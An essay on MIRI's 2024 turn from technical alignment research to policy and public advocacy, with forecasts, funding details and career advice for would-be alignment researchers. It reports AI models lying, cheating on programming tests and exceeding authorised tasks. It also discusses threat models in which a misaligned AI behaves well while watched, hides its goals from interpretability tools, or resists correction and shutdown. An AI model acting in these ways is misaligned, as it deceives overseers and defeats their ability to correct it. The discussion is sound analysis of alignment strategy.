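# MIRI's 2024 strategy shift and what it means for people considering technical alignment research

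## What MIRI was and what it changed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive abilities. For most of its history it was a research group, and one of the first to treat aligning such systems as a technical problem. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because its leaders thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time.

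Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. The word applies to today's chatbots too, but MIRI is concerned with systems smarter than the people who would have to check and correct them. Technical alignment research is the scientific and engineering work on how to align AI systems. It differs from policy and advocacy, and also from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. Technical alignment researchers work at universities, small nonprofits, and frontier labs, which are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models.

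The announcement included a forecast about the field and a decision about MIRI's own work. Whether a student or career-changer should still train for technical alignment research is a separate question, which MIRI touched on only in the announcement's footnotes.

### From building AI to aligning it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, nearly the opposite of its aim today. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, now the chief executive, writes that the institute assumed greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky came to believe this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem.

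From about 2006 to 2012 the main work was gathering people who might care about the problem. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI gave rise to the online community LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, as MIRI's own timeline records. (In its recent fundraising MIRI has described the whole stretch from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, which flattens a good deal.)

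In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to agent foundations, a mathematical programme on how idealised agents reason, decide and hold goals. Standard theory tends to treat the agent as separate from its world. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world, and would also have to reason about itself. MIRI's researchers tried to work out what good reasoning is under those conditions. One of their results, logical induction, concerns how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. In a 2018 research update, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, called the goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. The researchers did not expect such results to serve as a design for a safe machine.

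Soares used the same update to recruit engineers for a second programme, which MIRI had started in 2017. Its staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions about alignment, and they looked for a new basis for machine learning. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little until its outputs score well, but the resulting network is very hard to interpret. MIRI wanted an alternative that was as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. Soares acknowledged that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work. MIRI had also decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a particular reason to release them.

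In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. MIRI published so little of it that outsiders can hardly judge whether the ideas were bad or just slow to produce results. Years later, in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave a personal opinion that agent foundations had been "a slam dunk at the time". Sabien also thought that a research push dated in the comment to 2020 and 2021 (probably the tail of the same programme) had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

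The retreat from research started there, three years before the January 2024 announcement. MIRI's status report for the end of 2024 dates the first cuts to the alignment programme to late 2020 and 2021, and the move towards raising awareness and governance research to 2023. In between, MIRI was looking for a plan. It wrote up its background views, published dialogues with other alignment researchers, and helped set up a shared office for other groups such as Redwood Research. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size and made no effort to expand it.

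### The announcement of January 2024

Bourgon had been chief operating officer until he took over from Soares, who became president. In the update, he set out three objectives that MIRI had already adopted during 2023. The policy objective was to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. The communications objective was to explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy objective. The third objective, research, included technical alignment work and studies that would help the other two.

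MIRI wants the halt to be internationally enforced but not permanent. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. He also wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI ranked policy first because it had become less hopeful about technical solutions and slightly more hopeful about governments, after the release of ChatGPT made the public and policymakers more willing to listen.

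He described the demotion of research mildly, saying that policy and communications would "likely" be a higher priority and that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team.

Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research, dissented in a footnote. She objected to the emphasis on public communication but did not ask MIRI to return to its old programme. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and she wanted more empirical staff. She also thought persuading decision-makers at the labs was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. But the research she had in mind was largely technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards and the metrics behind them.

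### The communications strategy

The hedging was gone by May 2024, when communications manager Gretta Duleba wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Duleba believed that nothing less would prevent misaligned superintelligence from destroying humanity. She expected the usual legislative process, in which politicians trade concessions, to weaken any serious measure. She thought lawmakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that such a system would kill everyone, including their own children.

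MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Its next priority was their advisers, especially those with a national security background, followed by the general public, since elected officials want to please their voters. Duleba did not expect to convince most officially recognised AI experts and did not think she had to. She still wanted to keep arguing with very technical people because she thought only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

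Several people had told her to be more diplomatic, keep to respectable-sounding opinions and build up credibility. She refused because, she wrote, plenty of organisations were already taking that pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences notice when someone is managing them, and that a demand this large needs the whole argument behind it. She accepted that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term.

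MIRI made this bet with little data. Duleba admitted that the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure. People at MIRI agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but they had quite different ideas of how audiences think. Mitchell Howe reported in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that by spring Duleba saw these differences as a major obstacle to finishing anything.

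Because no government was close to agreeing to a halt, MIRI also asked governments and labs for something smaller, an off switch, meaning the legal and technical capacity to impose a halt later. Duleba meant international controls on the computing power used for AI, strong enough to stop any dangerous project, with procedures quick enough to use. A government could want that without sharing MIRI's view of how AI development will end, so it is presumably easier to ask for than a halt.

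Duleba also said her team would not invest in grass-roots advocacy or protests, though some staff took part in protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones, it would be too late. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time and energy were already a bottleneck and MIRI wanted someone else as a spokesperson.

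### Staff, output and money

At the start of 2024 the communications team was two people, Duleba and Rob Bensinger. By the end of April it had hired three more, including Howe. The team spent much of the year building capacity, missed its launch dates for a new website, and published less than some of its members had hoped. At the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky.

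The other new team works on technical governance, which means technical work that supports rules and treaties, such as finding ways to verify that a country is keeping to a limit on AI training. When Harlan Stewart revived MIRI's newsletter in April 2024, he listed Thiergart and Peter Barnett as the team's first members and gave a target of five to eight people by the end of the year. Their early tasks were to look for gaps in the labs' Responsible Scaling Policies (voluntary promises to match safety measures to a model's abilities) and to answer consultations from the EU, the UN and NIST, the American standards agency. The team later drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to stop dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep the safe AI applications already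 in use.

MIRI's hiring reflected its new work. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduced one recruit who had been Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council and another who was a data scientist with research experience at Epoch.

MIRI's total spending changed little. From 2019 to 2023, it ranged from $5.4 million (in 2022) to $7.7 million (in 2020) a year, and MIRI projected $5.6 million for 2024. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and gave a median projection of $8 million for 2026, made up of roughly $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work.

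### The book and after

MIRI's largest project of 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September. The book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI using anything like current techniques and understanding. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Some journalists called it essential, while others dismissed it. MIRI reported that members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

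At the end of 2024, MIRI had openly wondered whether the people who had funded its alignment research would fund advocacy. It tested this in December 2025, soon after the book came out, with its first fundraiser in six years. The fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Of that, $1.6 million was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 350 people gave the rest, more than half of them for the first time, though returning donors supplied 62% of the money. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Altogether, its reserves roughly tripled.

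MIRI has used the room to grow. In December 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time people, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. By the following spring the team had grown from five to thirteen, according to a summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125*; the five probably leaves out those two. The team now runs a daily AI news service. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026) introduced the service and listed the quarter's media appearances, all by Soares and Bourgon, so MIRI does seem to have found spokespeople other than Yudkowsky. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the large machine learning conference ICML and offered an eight-week research fellowship.

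MIRI has since dropped part of its 2024 plan. Its page for volunteers now asks readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same, which is the kind of grass-roots work Duleba had ruled out. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a film for cinemas. One LessWrong user, rcc (2026), objected that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, and so persuades viewers only that extinction would be bad. If that is right, the film conflicts with MIRI's reason for being blunt, which was to let people hear the whole argument.

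MIRI does much less alignment research than it used to. In January 2024 Bourgon wrote of continuing programmes and a growing research team. By the end of that year MIRI was supporting "some" alignment research, and its December 2025 appeal only briefly mentions "a small amount" of in-house work. The appeal describes a communications team and a governance team, but no agent foundations team. MIRI has not ruled out alignment research, but it is unlikely to hire a newcomer who wants to do it.

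## Why MIRI judged that alignment research would come too late

MIRI wrote in its January 2024 announcement that it had grown more doubtful that technical alignment work could succeed in time unless governments first slowed AI down. It did not argue that alignment is impossible. It thought that smarter-than-human AI might be close and that researchers understood far too little about how to align it. The public and politicians had also been more willing to listen than MIRI expected. For these reasons, MIRI considered a halt the most promising of several options that were all unlikely to succeed.

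### How much time was left

In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. MIRI took its exact definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the majority answered less than 10. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who answered 52. The respondents had chosen to work at MIRI, so the poll is better evidence of what MIRI believed than of when AGI will arrive.

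AGI in this sense need not be superintelligent, but MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after it. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long introduction to its position posted to LessWrong in August 2025, gives the example of Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. Computer hardware is also much faster than neurons, companies can add more of it, and a capable AI could work on improving itself. One commenter on *The Problem* objected that MIRI had skipped over a slower path. The commenter thought a takeover would look about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. Someone replied that they doubted anyone could model that period with much confidence.

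MIRI's timelines had not changed much. Bensinger, writing for himself rather than for MIRI, recalled in 2024 that various people there had moved to medians between 2030 and 2040 as early as 2016 or 2017, and had not shifted far since. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic, because they took the models as evidence that dangerous AI might need few new ideas or none. But MIRI had held short timelines throughout its second research programme, so short timelines alone cannot explain why it changed course in 2023.

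Other forecasters give later dates. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a survey about a demanding milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. Superforecasters put the chance of it happening this century at about 80%, which would imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047.

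Those dates would give researchers about fifteen years more than MIRI's median. But the milestone requires AI to outperform nearly everyone at every desk job, and AI could become dangerous well before then. The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with an 80% success rate. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate on newer tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large.

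Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks several public forecasters. Nearly all who changed their minds in 2025 moved to later dates, but all who did so between January and April 2026 moved to earlier ones. The AI Futures Project, whose timelines were already short, shortened them slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

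Much of this hardly affects MIRI's conclusion, though. In a Twitter exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, which Dai copied into the comments on MIRI's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer expected the present civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. *The Problem* likewise suggests that alignment could take multiple generations of researchers. If alignment needs ten good years, it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in 2032 or 2050. On Yudkowsky's view both dates are too early, so the argument depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

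### What researchers would have to understand

MIRI's announcement included only a few lines on the difficulty of alignment. In them, MIRI described present understanding as "vastly lower" than the task would probably require, and criticized most of the field for working on questions outside the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away from the start. *The Problem* explains what MIRI takes those difficulties to be.

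A system that can carry out long, complicated tasks has to keep working towards an outcome when something gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. MIRI expects a superintelligence to behave like this in the real world. If its goal were not the one its makers intended, it would work around any attempt to correct it or shut it down as it would any other obstacle, even without a survival instinct or ill will.

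Developers would therefore have to get the goal right before the system became powerful, and MIRI thinks they do not know how. Training does not let anyone put a particular goal into a network or check that the goal is there. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food. A trained AI could likewise learn a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Researchers call this problem inner alignment. MIRI considers it more basic than outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal.

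Researchers cannot yet settle this by looking inside the network. Interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers do, has made some progress, but MIRI doubts that even good tools would be enough. The same planning makes a system both useful and dangerous, so there is no separate faulty part to remove. And if developers reject every candidate that shows dangerous thoughts, they may select one whose dangerous thoughts are hidden from their tools.

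MIRI thinks the problem is much worse because researchers may get only one real attempt. Engineers usually make something work by letting it fail and then fixing it. But an AI that is too weak to seize power has good reason to behave well while people are watching, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could take over. MIRI accepts that a theory of intelligence might one day predict what it would do, but nobody could fully test the theory without giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* describes a related danger, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". In this scenario, a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas, but its alignment carries over much less well, and many of the existing safeguards break.

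According to MIRI, more money would not fix this. Whoever ran a crash programme would have to pick out the few people able to recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal from the many with strong reasons to oversell their own. OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after a wave of resignations. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* also argues that the understanding needed to aim an AI would let people make it more capable, and that the capability gains would probably come first.

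Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's two best-known figures, disagree about the main obstacle to solving alignment. Soares has written that alignment is probably a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, not much harder than others humanity has solved. He loses hope because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts, and because he expects most people to see the need to solve them only when it is too late. Yudkowsky doubts that present-day institutions can tell real alignment work from bogus work. More people working on the hard parts would help a good deal if Soares is right, but they would mostly produce more work that nobody can evaluate if Yudkowsky is.

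### Whether alignment is that hard

A comment under the announcement made an observation close to Soares's but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the situation is hopeless. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein gave up the assumption. Progress of that kind can be invisible from outside until it arrives. The commenter suspected that MIRI, like the physicists, had trusted its own concepts too much, and that when they led nowhere it decided further effort was doomed.

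This is a good objection to inferring from twenty slow years that the next ten will be slow too. It is a weaker answer to the worry that there will be only one attempt. Physicists could test Einstein's ideas and survive if the ideas were wrong, but a brilliant new theory of alignment would still get its decisive test in a system able to kill everyone. The commenter's examples of Einstein, Newton and Darwin are also all successes, and leave out the many fields that waited for such a person and never got one.

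Wei Dai objected that MIRI was overconfident. As Dai remembers it, MIRI used to be too sure that it could quickly solve both capabilities and alignment, and by 2024 it was probably too sure of the opposite. Dai put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about 50%, and the chance of doom if alignment succeeded at about 50% too, counting any loss of most of the future's value as doom. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Dai considered the lower estimates more than enough to justify a pause, so both sides favor slowing down.

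Dai and someone at MIRI disagreed about what MIRI should stake its reputation on. Dai feared that alignment might appear to go well for a few years, whether or not the progress was real, and that MIRI would then lose too much credibility to make any other case for caution. The person at MIRI accepted that people should trust MIRI less if its predictions failed, but admitted to being much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

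Yudkowsky's own forecasting record partly supports the charge. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy pointed out that he had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, mocked neural networks and played down computing power, and that language models turned out to do basically what people ask of them. Bensinger has conceded elsewhere that MIRI was wrong to consider more computing power without deep new insights an unlikely route to advanced AI. But he also noted that *The Value Learning Problem*, an early MIRI paper, already dealt with machines that understand their designers' intentions and do not act on them. Helpful chatbots therefore do not refute MIRI's main argument, but they should count as some evidence against it, since training has so far produced obedient systems more easily than the older warnings suggested.

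By 2026 the strongest case that alignment is tractable came from researchers inside the labs, who know the newest models best but work for companies with an interest in the answer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's disbanded team and is now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had not been sure that alignment would survive heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the early results were worrying. OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on programming tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the stakes.

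Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, is closer to MIRI's view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but argues that researchers have faced only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read and judge what a model has done, and misaligned models have tended to state their bad reasons in plain text. Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as a chief executive does, because such training would reward gathering resources and power. At the start of 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. It was still his main concern nearly two years later, when labs had hardly begun that kind of training. He thinks alignment may turn out to be about as hard as the Apollo programme, which was enormous but succeeded.

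Hubinger also expects that researchers will eventually need a training method they can trust without being able to check the result, which is close to MIRI's point about having a single attempt. He proposes to prepare by studying "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately misalign to test remedies. MIRI would question whether the lessons still hold for a system with a real chance to take over. I know of no experiment that settles this, and improvements in chatbot behavior will not settle it.

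The same disagreement underlies MIRI's complaint that the field works on the wrong things. A post called *PSA* recently repeated the criticism that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. One commenter replied that model organisms and better measurement may be "most of the action". That is true if the lessons from such work apply to superintelligence, and MIRI expects that they mostly will not.

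In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, so newer models are not automatically better aligned. But the tests did catch the problem, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. MIRI agrees that this kind of trial and error can work on current systems, but its argument is about a system clever enough to pass the tests while misaligned.

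### Why politics looked more hopeful

In March 2023 *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. The same year hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon then took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking attendees for their probability of doom, while senators and their staff took notes.

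These events showed that people would listen, but not that they would support a halt. Many people click on articles they disagree with, and three of the signatories ran companies that MIRI wanted to stop. MIRI said that public opinion would have to shift further. It also thought early policy work could be worth doing even if politicians ignored it at first, because governments might build on it after a serious AI accident.

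Thiergart doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. That period ends in January 2027, and the forecast looks right so far for US federal regulation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers resemble parts of MIRI's off switch, but they would apply only in the United States.

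Any halt would also need China's cooperation. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. MIRI was right that politicians would take the subject seriously, but they are still far from a treaty, and nobody has shown how much MIRI contributed to the change in their attitude.

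### Comparing long shots

Since MIRI expected even its policy work to fail, the case for that work depends on how it compares with other plans. Bensinger made the comparison most fully in 2024, in reply to *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US government should build superintelligence before its rivals did. Bensinger argued that this plan requires far more of a government than a ban does. Officials would have to understand the danger in detail and then run a project that solved a series of open scientific problems, perhaps within months. He likened this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. To support a ban, officials would only need to be frightened enough to say no, and governments already ban things often.

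This seems a little too kind to the ban. A worldwide halt would have to last for decades while chips and algorithms improved, and, as Matt Reardon pointed out on the EA Forum, even a small breakdown in international will could quickly lead to catastrophe. Bensinger grants that a pause is not a permanent solution, but he thinks that with luck it could gain quite a few decades. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem*, a reply to *The Problem*, strongly supports the off switch but calls a halt "both expensive and risky" and puts most hope in strategies that do not need one.

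Ranking the plans may also be a mistake, because each can make the other more useful. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could together reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". A halt would be worth much less if nobody used the extra time well. Bensinger partly agrees. He called MIRI's plan a "massive longshot" and wrote that humanity should not rely on it alone.

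Even if a halt is the best plan for humanity, MIRI may not be the best organisation to pursue it. On the EA Forum, a reader of MIRI's announcement asked how confident it was that a foundational research group could influence policy. Thiergart's dissent was more specific. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought the debate mainly lacked technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and lab leaders, while MIRI was offering philosophical arguments to the public. Thiergart also wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use, partly so that the labs would not be the only source of such knowledge. MIRI took some of this advice when it set up the technical governance team, but it still planned to spend more on outreach than on research in 2026.

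## What Yudkowsky and MIRI staff have told would-be researchers

MIRI's leaders have said far more about humanity's chances than about what individuals should do. When researchers have asked directly, the answers have ranged from "I don't know" to lists of employers. In 2022 MIRI was still looking for people with new alignment ideas, but its staff have since increasingly pointed newcomers towards policy.

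### Grim but still recruiting

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held a text chat with invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, and MIRI published the transcript that November. One guest asked what he would have the researchers there work on if he were dictator. Yudkowsky wrote that his first thought was "I don't know". The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he did not see a way out "through hard work alone". He thought people could only hope for a miracle and prepare to take advantage of it, where a miracle meant that some part of his picture of the problem turned out to be wrong in a helpful way.

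MIRI later quoted this in its 2024 announcement to show how dire things looked. In the chat itself, Yudkowsky was admitting he had no research plan to offer. When another guest asked for more direction, Yudkowsky asked what others were supposed to do when he wasn't sure what to try himself. He wanted to run large, unpublished machine learning projects with people he could trust, but didn't know how to set that up. He thought most of the field avoided the hard problems because people like projects they know will succeed and produce a paper. He still admired a few who tried. He thought the foundational ideas of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, were all wrong, but wrote that "if we had another 10 of him, something might go right".

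Yudkowsky was not directing people into policy work either. When a guest asked whether it would help to make the public afraid of AI research, he replied that this might cause a delay of three months or two years, and asked what the point would be if everyone still died. Eighteen months later, however, he was calling for a worldwide moratorium.

MIRI published more conversations that winter, ending the series with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a discussion with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. It then invited readers to ask the participants questions. Asked about hiring, MIRI said it was taking on few people but needed two kinds. The higher priority by far was people who could come up with promising new alignment ideas, but they seemed to be rare. MIRI also wanted executives who could run large alignment projects with little supervision, because Yudkowsky had a handful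 of ideas worth pursuing and too few people to lead them.

MIRI told people with ideas to post them on LessWrong, and wrote that it would be crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope" in them, at MIRI or elsewhere. It advised anyone else who wanted to work on alignment to consider Redwood Research, which needed engineers much more than MIRI did. No one needed a degree or a connection to try, but MIRI would judge the ideas, and it had liked very few of those it had seen.

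### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in the title of a LessWrong post that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He suggested that people who found this demotivating could aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky measured dignity in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, so raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. In percentage points, the first improvement hardly seems worth a career. He wanted a measure that would keep people working even when they did not expect to succeed.

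Yudkowsky was not telling researchers to stop. He wrote that it was better for MIRI to have tried and failed than for nobody to have tried, and he counted interpretability research as a gain in dignity even though he expected it to come too late. He was sad that humanity had not put thousands of its most brilliant young people to work on the real difficulties of alignment rather than on theoretical physics. He did say he was taking some time off himself, after years of pushing hard enough to partly burn out.

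He also warned researchers not to assume that a weak plan would work just because everyone was doomed otherwise. Someone who makes one such assumption tends to make another when the next unpleasant fact turns up, and is soon planning for a world that does not exist. He thought the people able to use any unexpected opportunity would be those who had kept an accurate picture of their situation.

The date confused readers, as did a passage near the end in which Yudkowsky agreed that the whole post was an April Fool's joke. A colleague at MIRI clarified, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title and that passage were jokes but the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and let them choose their own research directions without approval from Yudkowsky or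 Soares. Not everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The sample is small, but three of the five answers imply roughly a one-in-three chance of things going well.

One reader complained that Yudkowsky expected nearly every approach to fail but had not said what other researchers should do, which had left some of them feeling abandoned. The colleague, now giving a personal opinion, recommended trying to solve alignment, especially by new approaches. The colleague also suggested building up skilled teams such as Redwood's and recruiting physicists, who might see the problem differently. The colleague saw much value in more people trying, even if they were pessimistic at first, and thought alignment research was still the most likely source of good surprises, though Yudkowsky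 might disagree on that last point.

One reader wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer expect the experts to do it. Another expected the post to demotivate some people and harm them psychologically.

### Human enhancement before alignment

Yudkowsky had asked what a delay would be for, and by 2023 he hoped it would be for enhancing human intelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a few years would not be enough to solve alignment, though he also doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up and help.

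The strongest statement against alignment research is in a footnote to MIRI's January 2024 announcement. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares both believe humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability. They think it should pursue human cognitive enhancement, for example by uploading (running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer), so that smarter people can then work out alignment. In another footnote, MIRI gives a practical reason from Soares. Regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI, whereas enhancement is much less risky and it is clearer what would count as success.

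According to the footnote about Yudkowsky and Soares, people at MIRI have different levels of hope about alignment research. In the comments, someone at MIRI added that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. MIRI also still often advised researchers and engineers who did not fit its own research to apply to Redwood, so it probably did not want everyone to stop doing alignment research.

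Yudkowsky has put his view more bluntly on LessWrong, where he summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". He thinks that neither experiments on AI systems too weak to be dangerous nor theories on paper will solve the alignment problem. When a researcher asked how enhanced people would solve it, he replied that they could do it however they liked, and that any group still needing his hints "should wait and augment harder".

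One reader thought this attitude was bad for the field, because many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics but did useful work once someone had given them the foundations. A defender answered that Yudkowsky had already published more than a million words to explain his approach, but also thought that few researchers had managed to take it further. If so, the problem may be the approach itself, the difficulty of teaching it, or the people who tried to learn it, and only the last clearly calls for smarter people.

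Another reader thought Yudkowsky's plan was worse than the labs' hope of handing alignment over to future AI systems, because society would accept much tighter control over an AI than over a person. But an enhanced human would at least start out with human values, and MIRI thinks nobody can yet check what goals a trained AI has.

The bigger difficulty is time, since someone born with enhanced intelligence this year would not be doing research until the late 2040s, and uploading does not exist. The plan therefore depends on a long halt to AI development. Without one, it offers no better way to solve alignment in time. MIRI does not seem to have turned the plan into advice for individuals.

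### Rogero on frontier labs

The most detailed career advice from anyone at MIRI came in June 2025 from Joe Rogero, a member of its communications team and former reliability engineer. He published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* under his own name on LessWrong and the EA Forum, with a link to MIRI's site. Several promising software engineers had asked him whether they should take such a job, and he always answered "No".

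He meant safety jobs too. In his view the labs exist to make AI more powerful, and most of their safety work either helps them do so or gives them an excuse to continue. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a breakthrough in making chatbots that companies could sell. Even a test for dangerous abilities can give engineers a score to improve.

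Rogero went through five arguments for joining a lab. One is that labs have the newest models, the most computing power and many of the best researchers, so they may be the best place to work on alignment. He credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark research. But he expected labs to use any result that could advance capabilities, and doubted that one more researcher would change much. A researcher who made an important discovery might also be under contract not to take it outside the company.

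He had more sympathy for the idea that an insider could blow the whistle. In an earlier comment he had said he was somewhat in favour of having a few competent, safety-minded people at the major labs, in case the labs became more secretive. But he expected labs to keep the most sensitive information for senior staff, so a recruit would probably not see it. A whistleblower also tends to get only one chance, and if the danger grows gradually, they may wait for clearer proof until it is too late.

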